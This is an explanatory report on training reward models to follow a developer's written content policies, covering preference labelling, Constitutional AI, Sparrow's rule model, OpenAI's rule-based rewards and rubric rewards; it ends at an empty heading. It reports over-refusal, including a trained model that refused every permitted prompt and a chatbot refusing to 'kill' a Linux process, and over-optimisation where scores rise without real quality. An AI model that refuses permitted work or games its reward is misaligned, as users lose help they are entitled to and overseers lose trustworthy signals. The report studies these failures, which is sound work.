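# Tailoring reward models to a developer's written policies, and how well they generalise

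## Reward models, written policies and the kinds of generalisation at issue

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer's quality. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores late in training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

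*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goals were hard to specify. Many developers now write their goals down in content policies, model specifications or a customer's safety guidelines, and want a reward model whose scores follow the document. Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. For a reward model tailored to a document, several quite different things can count as a new case.

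### From pairs of answers to a score

The training data usually consist of comparisons. In the common pipeline described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), developers sample between four and nine answers to each prompt, and labellers rank them from best to worst. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs, and each pair records which answer the labeller preferred. The reward model begins as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number, then train the whole model to fit the labellers' choices.

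A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the choices. It treats each answer as having a hidden strength r, and the labeller's choice as a noisy sign of that strength:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% chance that the labeller prefers answer 1. That chance rises to 73% if answer 1 leads by 1, and to 95% if it leads by 3. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer led by 1, and 1.31 if it trailed by 1. Lowering the average loss raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

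The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. This matters because many written policies draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers, and comparisons alone do not show where that line is. The labeller has to pick a winner even when both answers break the rules.

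### The reinforcement-learning loop

In the standard setup, each round of reinforcement learning is a single step. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the language model writes a complete answer, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, and the algorithm makes that answer more or less likely depending on the score.

Maximising the score and nothing else would go wrong, because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement and some bad text scores well. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and fluent mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers among the results of runs that went off the rails. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The algorithm maximises the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

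r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model under training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the score by 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the answers the model now writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

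β determines how strongly a score gap changes the model's behaviour. In the ideal solution to this problem, a gap of 1 between two answers multiplies their starting odds by e^(1/β), which is a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training runs may not reach this ideal, but the effect is in the same direction. With a small β, a gap that represents 73% agreement among labellers can become near-certainty in the model's behaviour, and so can a gap of the same size caused by a scoring error.

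### What a written policy contains

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a prompted language model, called a grader, to score answers against individual rules. They divide the written policy into two parts. The content policy is a taxonomy that defines which requests count as unsafe, and the behaviour policy assigns a type of response to each category in the taxonomy.

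The simplified policy in their experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it had three types of response. A hard refusal contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A soft refusal also declines, but with care for the person. For example, someone who asks for methods of self-harm should get an apology that acknowledges their emotional state. In the third type, the model complies with the request.

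Much of the difficulty lies at the boundary between requests a policy allows and those it forbids. A request to write a hateful post and a request to judge whether a post is hateful share most of their vocabulary, yet a behaviour policy may require the model to refuse the first and carry out the second. Over-refusal, or declining a request that the written policy allows, often starts from this kind of surface resemblance. Lambert reprints an early chatbot's reply to a question about how to kill a Linux process, a routine computer operation. The chatbot declined to help harm Linux processes or "any other living being". Lambert attributes such failures largely to the guidelines behind the training data and to deployment settings, not to RLHF as a technique.

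Policies also differ in how much they leave to interpretation. Mu and colleagues contrast their detailed rules with Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method whose principles could be as general as choosing the less harmful response, which left the judging model to determine what counted as harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised again in 2026, covers intended behaviour well beyond unsafe requests. Lambert values such documents because they let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its designers intended. Outsiders usually don't know how much effort a developer put into making the model comply.

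The word "policy" has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, where it means a function from situations to probabilities of actions. A thermostat that switches the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F has a policy in this sense. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer, so the policy is the language model itself, and "policy optimisation" means training it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings, in the phrases "novel safety policies" and "policy optimization". This report uses "written policy" for the text and "trained model" for the language model under training.

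### Two policies and one pair of answers

Suppose that a children's tutoring company and a film studio that wants help with scripts build products on the same language model. A user of each product asks for a scene in which two brothers fight a duel. One candidate answer describes the wounds and the younger brother's death in detail. The other keeps the duel offstage and has a servant report what happened. The tutoring company ranks the offstage version higher because its written policy bars graphic violence. The studio ranks the graphic version higher because its policy permits graphic violence and a director needs a scene that shows the fight.

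Neither company has made a mistake, and published test material contains policies that conflict in the same way. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 200 prompts built around five organisations with different safety needs. The policy for a game developer permits graphic scenes of fights and wars, including blood and dead bodies, but not severed limbs. The policy for a publisher of books for readers aged 5 to 16 allows only general historical mentions of battles, without violent detail.

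A fixed reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so its criteria are stored in its weights. If the tutoring firm and the studio share one, it gives an answer the same score whichever company's product sent the request. For the duel, it might score the graphic version 2 and the offstage version 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a predicted 73% preference for the graphic version. That ordering is right for the studio and wrong for the tutoring firm. Swapping the scores would make it wrong for the studio instead, and no other pair of scores would be right for both.

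The same reasoning puts a ceiling on accuracy over a whole test set. Let q be the share of pairs that the two policies rank in opposite orders. On each disputed pair, a fixed reward model is right for one company and wrong for the other, which makes an average of one half. On the remaining pairs it can at best be right for both. Its accuracy averaged over the two policies therefore cannot exceed

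(1 − q) · 1 + q · ½ = 1 − q/2

For example, if q is 0.3, the ceiling is 85%. This is an average, and accuracy can differ between the two developers. A reward model that follows the studio's policy on every disputed pair may reach 100% for the studio but only 70% for the tutoring firm. Better labellers, more labels or a larger reward model don't raise the ceiling, because the reward model still lacks information about whose policy applies.

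When developers pool the two companies' labels, the reward gap between the answers in a disputed pair depends on how many labels each company supplies. If the labels are evenly split, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero. Reinforcement learning then favours neither answer, and the starting model's existing tendencies determine which one it gives. If the studio supplies four-fifths of the labels, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, in favour of the graphic version, and the children's product is trained towards that version too.

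Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, found that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness did worse than chance on comparisons of harmlessness, and vice versa. The two criteria evidently conflict, yet a single reward model trained on both sets of comparisons learned both. It could probably tell from the prompts which criterion applied, because the harmlessness data came from labellers who were deliberately attacking the model. This result doesn't contradict the ceiling, which applies only where the same prompt and the same answers are judged under contrary policies, as with the duel.

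A developer can avoid this ceiling by training a separate reward model for each written policy, or by building a policy-conditioned reward model, which takes the policy text as an additional input and can score the same answer differently when that text changes. Jiang and colleagues argue for the second option because every policy change otherwise requires new human labels, a retrained reward model and another run of reinforcement learning. Supplying the text removes the ceiling but does not guarantee that the scores will depend on the text in the right way.

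### Five questions inside "does it generalise?"

A developer who asks whether a tailored reward model generalises may mean any of five things, and good evidence on one can leave the others unresolved.

The least demanding kind of generalisation is to new prompts. The written policy and the source of the answers stay the same, and only the requests change. For example, the tutoring firm's labellers compared stories about sword fights, and now a child asks for a story about a car crash. Developers usually test this by holding back some of the labelled pairs and counting how often the reward model orders them as the labellers did. Pairs held back at random are an easy test because they resemble the training pairs. A harder test uses requests at the boundary of the content policy, such as the request to judge a hateful post.

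Reinforcement learning itself produces new kinds of answer. The reward model learns from answers that existed before the training run, but must then score answers that the run has changed to raise that score. Bai and colleagues isolated the effect by splitting a set of comparisons in half, fitting one reward model to each half, and training a language model against only one of the two (Lambert also describes this experiment). Both scores rose together at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. High accuracy on held-back pairs gives no assurance against it, since those pairs also date from before the run.

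Unseen policies are written policies that played no part in training the reward model. They are a problem mainly for policy-conditioned reward models, because a fixed reward model cannot take a new policy as input. Testing generalisation to unseen policies requires withholding whole policies, not just pairs. Zhang and colleagues, who train the language model itself to follow a policy placed in its instructions, withheld several policies, including one that permits drug-related content and one that permits violence together with weapons. How much such a test shows depends on how far the withheld policy differs from the training policies. A new combination of familiar categories is presumably easier than a rule that reverses a familiar one. Jiang and colleagues report that earlier safety classifiers, which mostly learned from a fixed set of policies, overfitted to that set and became too cautious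 under unfamiliar ones. This error would affect the film studio most, since its duel would be marked unsafe even though its policy permits it.

A reward model also has to score cases that the policy does not mention. The game developer in the benchmark bars severed limbs, for example, but the excerpt on violence has no rule about a robot that loses an arm. The model's score for that scene may be wrong, but there may also be no agreed answer to compare it with, so a test needs an outside standard, such as the judgement of the people who drafted the policy. Human labellers face the same problem. When Mu and colleagues had people rank answers to requests about self-harm, some of them favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The instructions were vague, so the labellers relied on their own assumptions, and a reward model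 trained on their rankings would have learned those assumptions as if they were policy.

The remaining question is how the language model trained with these scores behaves in use, where conversations and tasks are often unlike any training prompt. Even if the reward model had scored every training answer exactly as the tutoring firm would, the trained model might have learned something narrower than the policy, such as avoiding the word "sword", or something broader, such as avoiding sad endings. The training method also matters. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets by compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Under the changed rule, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training by imitation of worked examples cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. However, navigation answers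 can be checked in a way that compliance with a rule about violence in children's stories mostly cannot. The results give some reason to expect that conduct learned through reinforcement learning will carry over to new conditions, but they cannot show how faithfully a model would follow a written policy there.

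## Teaching a reward model a policy through labelled comparisons

The oldest way to get a written policy into a reward model is through labelled comparisons. Developers rewrite the policy as instructions, people or an AI system compare answers under those instructions, and a fixed reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model learns about the policy only through these labels.

### Labelling under instructions

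Labellers can't apply most policies as written, so someone has to decide what good, mediocre and bad answers look like for each kind of request. Mu and colleagues give a simplified example for requests that the model should refuse outright. An answer with a short apology and a statement of inability scores 7 out of 7. Labellers deduct a point for each undesirable feature, such as judgemental language, and give a 1 to any refusal that contains disallowed content.

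In their experiment, labellers with several months' practice on similar prompts generated four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. They also supplied an ideal answer, which they either copied from the four or wrote themselves. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, which discards information about how much better one answer is than another. A perfect refusal scores one point higher than a slightly preachy one and six points higher than instructions for a crime, but the standard Bradley–Terry loss treats both pairs simply as wins for the perfect refusal.

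Small choices of wording in the labelling instructions can shape the whole dataset. In Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants, the company asked labellers only to choose the more harmless answer, and a canned "I can't answer that" is completely harmless. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) suspect in *Constitutional AI* that this produced a lot of data favouring evasion. They later told the people who tested finished models to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. But the reward model still reflected the old labels, and as reinforcement learning against it continued, testers rated the trained model as less harmless, probably because it was becoming increasingly evasive.

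Human labels are also expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives unsourced rules of thumb of $2 to $5 per comparison and 100,000 to 500,000 pairs per finished dataset, which implies at least $200,000 for labels alone. The guide recommends three annotators per pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is only 67%, so this removes every pair without a unanimous verdict. That is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but under a written policy the contested pairs probably cluster at the boundary of what the policy allows, where training examples are most useful.

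### Constitutional AI's labelling procedure

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The assistant in training writes two answers to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one of these principles, the feedback model must judge which answer is less harmful and choose the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. It assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, are the reward model's training targets.

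A probability carries more information than a bare choice. If the feedback model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the reward model's loss on that pair is lowest when A's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With a hard label for A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results from probabilities than from hard labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model was well calibrated, meaning that when it stated 70%, it was right roughly 70% of the time.

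Having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose made larger models more accurate, but the reasoning usually settled on one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. As a crude fix, the researchers forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.41. In the ideal solution to the reinforcement-learning problem, with β at 0.1, a gap of that size multiplies an answer's odds by about 58. A looser range of 20% to 80%, which they also tried and found less helpful, would allow a factor of about a million.

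The final dataset combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the feedback model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. The reward model was still a fixed one, because it never received the principle behind a label. It therefore learned a blend of the constitution's principles, in proportions set by the random draw, as with the pooled labels of the tutoring company and the film studio. Bai and colleagues found that this blending made the reward model more robust than labelling everything under one principle did.

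Random draws can also pair a comparison with a principle that has little to do with it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that selects, from a pool of 100 rules, the five on which the two answers differ most, with a bonus for rules close to the prompt's topic. An AI judge rates both answers on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average is labelled as better. In January 2025, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels had the highest safety score on RewardBench, a public leaderboard with more than 160 other entries. However, RewardBench measures general safety judgement, so a high score is weak evidence of fidelity to a particular document. Because the five rules are weighted equally, two minor rules could also outweigh a serious one.

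### Sparrow's separate model for rule breaches

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with the help of web searches. They set people two tasks. In one, people chose the best of several replies. In the other, each person received a single rule, tried to lure the chatbot into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had, so each of these labels referred to one rule.

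The first task supplied data for an ordinary preference model. The second supplied data for a rule model, which takes a dialogue and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule at any point. During reinforcement learning, the training program scored each of Sparrow's replies against all the rules and averaged the scores. It then rescaled that average and the preference score to comparable ranges and added them. Smaller automatic rewards encouraged valid and concise replies. One drawback is that a plain average gives all 23 rules equal weight, so moving from certain compliance to certain breach of one rule changes the average by only 1/23, or about 0.04, before rescaling, and a threat counts no more than a reply that wanders off topic.

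To test the value of rule-by-rule labels, Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers on 70% of 538 dialogues and tested them on the rest. One classifier received the text of each rule, and the other learned only whether a dialogue broke any rule. A classifier's score was the chance that it ranked a random rule-breaking dialogue above a random compliant one. The rule-reading classifier scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-reading classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. Part of the difference may come from design, because the rule-reading classifier answered yes or no in words while the general one used an added numerical layer. Raters also agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53) than when they judged harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect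 agreement.

Labelling each rule separately did not make up for a shortage of data. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of conversations when people deliberately tried to make it do so, but training did not improve how well it followed the rules about stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The team had collected less data on these five rules out of concern for the raters' well-being. Glaese and colleagues suggest two other causes. Web searches often turned up convincing support for bad answers, and many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them.

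### What a comparison leaves out

Most comparison data lack even Sparrow's link between label and rule. The tutoring company's labeller prefers the story with the offstage duel because of the ban on graphic violence, but the label would fit a ban on death equally well, or a preference for stories in which a servant brings news. Only other pairs can separate these explanations, for instance one in which a grandfather dies peacefully in the better story. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a small scoring layer, or head, on top of an unchanged model, makes the same point: "Which pairs train the head decides which reward it learns."

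A rule that decides few pairs has little influence on the training loss, and a reward model that fails to learn it loses little accuracy on the usual test. If a rule decides 1% of comparisons and the model guesses at random on those, accuracy falls by half a percentage point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 68% to 75% as good accuracy on held-back pairs, so a drop that small would be indistinguishable from noise. Yet the rule could easily be one of the most important in the policy, because serious breaches tend to be rare.

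Developers sometimes deliberately leave out a criterion that has few positive examples. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a reward model for AI agents that handle personal information. Its annotators wrote out their reasons, but the reward model learns only from their preferences and from yes-or-no labels for leaks. The researchers excluded labels for omissions as too sparse to learn from, because annotators had flagged omissions in only 16.7% of cases, compared with 57.6% for leaks. Omissions can therefore affect the score only through their influence on annotators' overall preferences.

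*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) infers a short list of written principles from a set of labelled comparisons. A developer could check the list against the original policy, though a list that short will probably recover the common reasons behind the labels and miss the rare ones.

### The model that refused everything

The clearest published failure of this method comes from OpenAI, where Mu and colleagues' first reinforcement-learning run on human safety labels produced a model that refused every permitted prompt in the evaluation set. The model also had a perfect safety score, so the run would have looked like a success if they had tested only safety.

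They traced the fault to the mix of examples. Labellers had instructions to collect varied answers, but the instructions did not specify how many permitted prompts should include a refusal among the poor answers, and only a third did. As a result, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers on permitted prompts and a high score on forbidden ones, which probably made refusal the safest choice whenever the trained model could not tell the two apart. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set.

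To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each permitted prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50, then retrained. The second model no longer refused everything, though it still declined about 15% of permitted requests in a human evaluation. The problem arose because the data for permitted prompts lacked refusals, not because labellers misjudged the answers they saw, and a random set of held-back pairs would have had the same gap. The team discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, which Mu and colleagues say is often the case.

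### What it costs to change the policy

If the tutoring company decides to allow moderate violence in history lessons, it has to relabel its data and train both models again. Putting this off can leave the model with a high over-refusal rate, as Mu and colleagues found when they trained one against a reward model built on outdated safety labels. Even a minor clarification of the instructions can force a team to discard data or spend a long time collecting it again.

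An AI labeller makes it much cheaper to relabel comparisons when a policy changes. In the Constitutional AI experiments, over-trained models became too harsh or added stock reassurance to their answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve. They didn't have to recruit new labellers, but they still had to retrain the reward model and the assistant.

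There is a good argument for labelled data where the policy is stable. Some of the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced models that instead read a developer's policy each time they classify a piece of content. It criticises conventional classifiers because such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", but concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform the new models, and recommends considering them for more complex risks. Conventional classifiers also run faster and cost less. They sort content and do not supply rewards for training, but they learn a policy in the same indirect way as reward models trained on labels, so the advantage plausibly extends to those models.

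That advantage depends on having plenty of labels. When Mu and colleagues cut their human safety data to 518 answers, the trained model produced slightly more unsafe content and over-refused slightly more often. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tries to ease label shortages by using trusted human labels to guide AI annotation on a much larger scale.

### Labelling against a specification in 2025 and 2026

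OpenAI originally intended to give its Model Spec to researchers and data labellers as guidelines for RLHF, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. But OpenAI's more recent *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as written mainly for human readers and does not tie it to any particular training method. Different behaviours often need different techniques, and training can lag behind revisions or accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models, which leaves little time for a large labelling campaign.

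OpenAI still uses expert labels, but it now uses some of them to train a model to apply a policy it is given as text, whereas a conventional classifier learns the verdicts of a single policy. To build the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI rewarded a model for matching human experts' judgements about how a policy applied. For its reasoning models, OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, in which the reward model has access to the safety policies, as *Security practices in AI development* (2025) explains.

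Anthropic has stayed closer to the 2022 procedure. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. The company gave no figure for how much these rankings contribute. The new constitution replaces the old standalone principles with long explanations, because Anthropic believes a model that understands the reasons for a rule will apply it better in unfamiliar situations.

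Coverage remains a problem in this newer work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that nearly all of its harmlessness training at the time of Claude 4 was chat without tools. It has since added tools to those training environments and varied the accompanying instructions. It also trains Claude on documents about the constitution, which are neither comparisons nor sample answers. This training improved Claude's alignment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

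## Scoring each rule of a policy separately

A reward model that learns a policy from labelled comparisons can miss some of the rules. OpenAI's rule-based rewards instead use a grader during reinforcement learning to check each new answer against short statements taken from the policy. A formula turns the grader's verdicts into part of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to continue.

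### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when asked one specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when asked to rate an answer against a long policy. They therefore broke their behaviour policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's request or values, and that it contains unsafe content.

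For each proposition, the grader receives the conversation and a prompt that describes the relevant policy, with an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no". The training program estimates how likely the proposition is to be true from the probabilities the grader assigns to the two words, not from its reply. The grader was a model trained only to be helpful, because such a model labelled disallowed content more precisely.

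Whether a proposition counts for or against an answer depends on the response type that the policy prescribes. Encouragement to seek professional help belongs in a soft refusal to someone who mentions self-harm, but it is a fault in a hard refusal. For each response type, a set of rules sorts answers into five classes:

- ideal
- acceptable, with flaws of style
- unacceptable, but free of disallowed content
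- illogical
- containing disallowed content

The program estimates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescales the five results to sum to one. If an ideal refusal needs three features and the grader gives each a 90% probability, the product is 0.73. If one of the three drops to 5%, the product falls to 0.04, even though the other two are still at 90%.

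All of this assumes that the program is given the correct response type for each prompt. An automatic system chose the type for the training prompts. Human labels agreed with it on 96% of the prompts it marked for soft refusal, 90% of those it marked for hard refusal and 85% of those it marked as permitted. On the remaining prompts, even accurate grading may have enforced the wrong set of rules.

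### Fitting the weights

The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_help is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Each feature φᵢ is the estimated probability of one proposition or class, and wᵢ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the response type.

Finding good weights requires answers whose correct ranking is known. Mu and colleagues generated these automatically, with four answers for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a forbidden request, a language model without safety training wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one answer with the forbidden content. A program checked that each answer had the intended features and generated a new one if it did not. Because the researchers had specified the faults in advance, nobody had to rank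 the answers. The only human labels were on 518 answers, for which the researchers marked which propositions were true so that they could refine the grader's prompts.

The weights minimise a hinge loss. For every pair in which the policy ranks answer a above answer b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

and the program averages this over all pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least 1.

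In an invented example, a user asks for a hateful post, and the helpfulness model scores a plain refusal at 1.0, a judgmental refusal at 1.2 and the post at 2.0. The policy requires the reverse order. Without rules, the loss is 1 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 for the plain refusal against the judgmental one, 2.0 for the plain refusal against the post and 1.8 for the judgmental refusal against the post. The mean is about 1.67. The example then adds rules with weights of +1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −2.5 for forbidden content, and assumes that the grader assigns every verdict a probability of 0 or 1.

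| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses (+1) | Judgmental (−1.5) | Forbidden content (−2.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1.0 | Yes | No | No | 2.0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.7 |
| Hateful post | 2.0 | No | No | Yes | −0.5 |

The leads are now 1.3, 1.2 and 2.5. All exceed 1, so the mean loss is zero.

Real graders are less certain. If this one gave a 60% probability that the second answer was judgmental, the penalty would shrink from 1.5 to 0.9 and the total would rise to 1.3. The plain refusal would then lead by 0.7, giving a loss of 0.3 on that pair. Further fitting could reduce that loss by increasing the penalty, so fitted weights can correct for a grader's low probabilities as well as for the helpfulness model's scores.

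The hinge loss also limits how strong the rules become because, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it stops falling once the better response leads by 1. OpenAI says the aim is to enforce the safety preferences without changing the total more than necessary, so that the helpfulness model can still influence qualities such as writing style.

With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough for a low error rate. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for disallowed content. The hand-set weights generally caused more over-refusal than fitted ones. At their original size, they produced a model that gave only 2.9% of its hard refusals in the ideal style. This rose to 67.5% when the researchers multiplied every weight by ten, compared with 76.7% for fitted weights.

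### How the trained models behaved

Mu and colleagues compared three large models, one trained with helpfulness data alone, one that also used human safety labels, and one trained with the rules. The model with human labels was the repaired version, trained after the run that refused everything. Team members who knew the policy well judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The table also gives results on public prompts. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, checked answers to 790 unsafe requests from real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4 checked for over-refusal on 198 harmless requests that contained alarming words.

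| Training signal | Safe answers (human raters) | Permitted requests answered (human raters) | Safe answers (Llama Guard 2) | Harmless public requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

Compared with human labels, the rules scored 2.7 points lower on safety and 12.3 points higher on permitted requests. They also scored higher on the paper's summary measure, an F1 score that weights the two equally, with 97.1 against 91.7. A developer that considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals could still reasonably prefer the human labels. The human evaluation was small, with 283 permitted requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal. On the public prompts, the rules' advantage on permitted requests was only four points.

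The team's main automatic evaluation reuses the graders from training. It uses new prompts and replaces the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds, but a fault that a grader fails to detect would not be penalised in training and would also be missed in the test. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of correlated errors. The human ratings and Llama Guard 2 results are therefore better evidence, and both rank the three models for safety in the same order as the automatic evaluation.

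Accuracy depends heavily on which model does the grading. Across four model sizes, average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest, which is worse than a coin toss, to 68%, 75% and 94% for a model of about GPT-4's size. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers refined the prompts on answers from the same labelled set. Accuracy also varied widely between propositions. The largest grader recognised threatening language with 99.6% accuracy but was right only 83% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with a request. Accuracy at judging whether an answer stated an inability to comply fell from 94% for the second-smallest grader to 29% for the next size up, then rose to 98% for the largest. A developer that changes graders therefore has to test every proposition again.

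Larger graders reduced over-refusal in the trained model while safety stayed roughly constant. Small graders seem mainly to have encouraged refusal. In other experiments, training on the synthetic ideal answers without the rules made the model only moderately safer. Using the rules without those answers worked well for safety but increased over-refusal. Removing the helpfulness score on safety prompts also increased over-refusal slightly.

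The mix of training prompts also mattered. The model initially wrote poor soft refusals, when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as permitted prompts. The researchers fixed this without changing the rules, by adding soft-refusal prompts until the two numbers were roughly equal. Even a correct reward can have little effect on cases that rarely come up in training.

### Adding rules to a flawed reward model

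Because the hinge loss includes the existing reward model's score, developers can fit the rules to counteract that model's particular errors. Mu and colleagues tried this on two flawed reward models. The first had been trained on human safety labels, which led to excessive caution. Adding the rules cut over-refusal in the trained model by 16 percentage points.

The published results for the second reward model, which had learned from outdated safety data, are inconsistent. The text reports better safety and a 10% reduction in over-refusal. The appendix shows one measure rising from 80.1% to 90.8% and the other from 96.8% to 97.9%, but the column headings appear to be swapped, since several other rows match the text only when the headings are reversed. With the headings reversed, the large gain is in safety, and over-refusal hardly changes because the outdated model already refused few permitted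 requests. Both measures improved on either reading. The effect on style is clear, as the share of hard refusals in the ideal form rose from 0% to 75.2%.

This helps when a policy changes. If the tutoring company decides that refusals should no longer mention its guidelines, it can edit the rules, check the grader's accuracy and refit the weights without discarding its old comparisons. OpenAI says that developers can update the rules without extensive retraining. But the language model won't reflect the new rules in its behaviour until it has gone through more reinforcement learning.

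### Rubric rewards

Researchers have since extended the idea from safety to open-ended tasks such as medical advice and creative writing. They call the list of criteria a rubric, and it often differs from one prompt to the next. In the standard formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, a grader gives each criterion a verdict sᵢ of 1 or 0, and the reward is

R = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

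with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. A negative weight marks behaviour to avoid. If a rubric has weights of 3, 2, 1 and −2, an answer that meets the first two criteria and commits the fault scores (3 + 2 − 2)/6 = 0.5.

Adding up yes-or-no verdicts produces many ties. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five scores, and reinforcement learning can't favour one of two tied answers. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, replace each verdict with the grader's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", which is close to OpenAI's 2024 design. They also report that a rubric system built from off-the-shelf models averaged 71.3% accuracy over ten tests when it compared two answers, but 42.1% when it scored each answer alone. Ties probably explain part of the gap.

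Graders are still much better at some criteria than others. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source software that calls the grader separately for each criterion, so that its judgement of one doesn't affect its judgement of another. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the grader matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four qualities scored on a scale, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. It caught 70% of answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Reinforcement learning against such a grader could easily produce long-winded answers, even if the rubric penalised them.

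### Inferring the criteria from preferences

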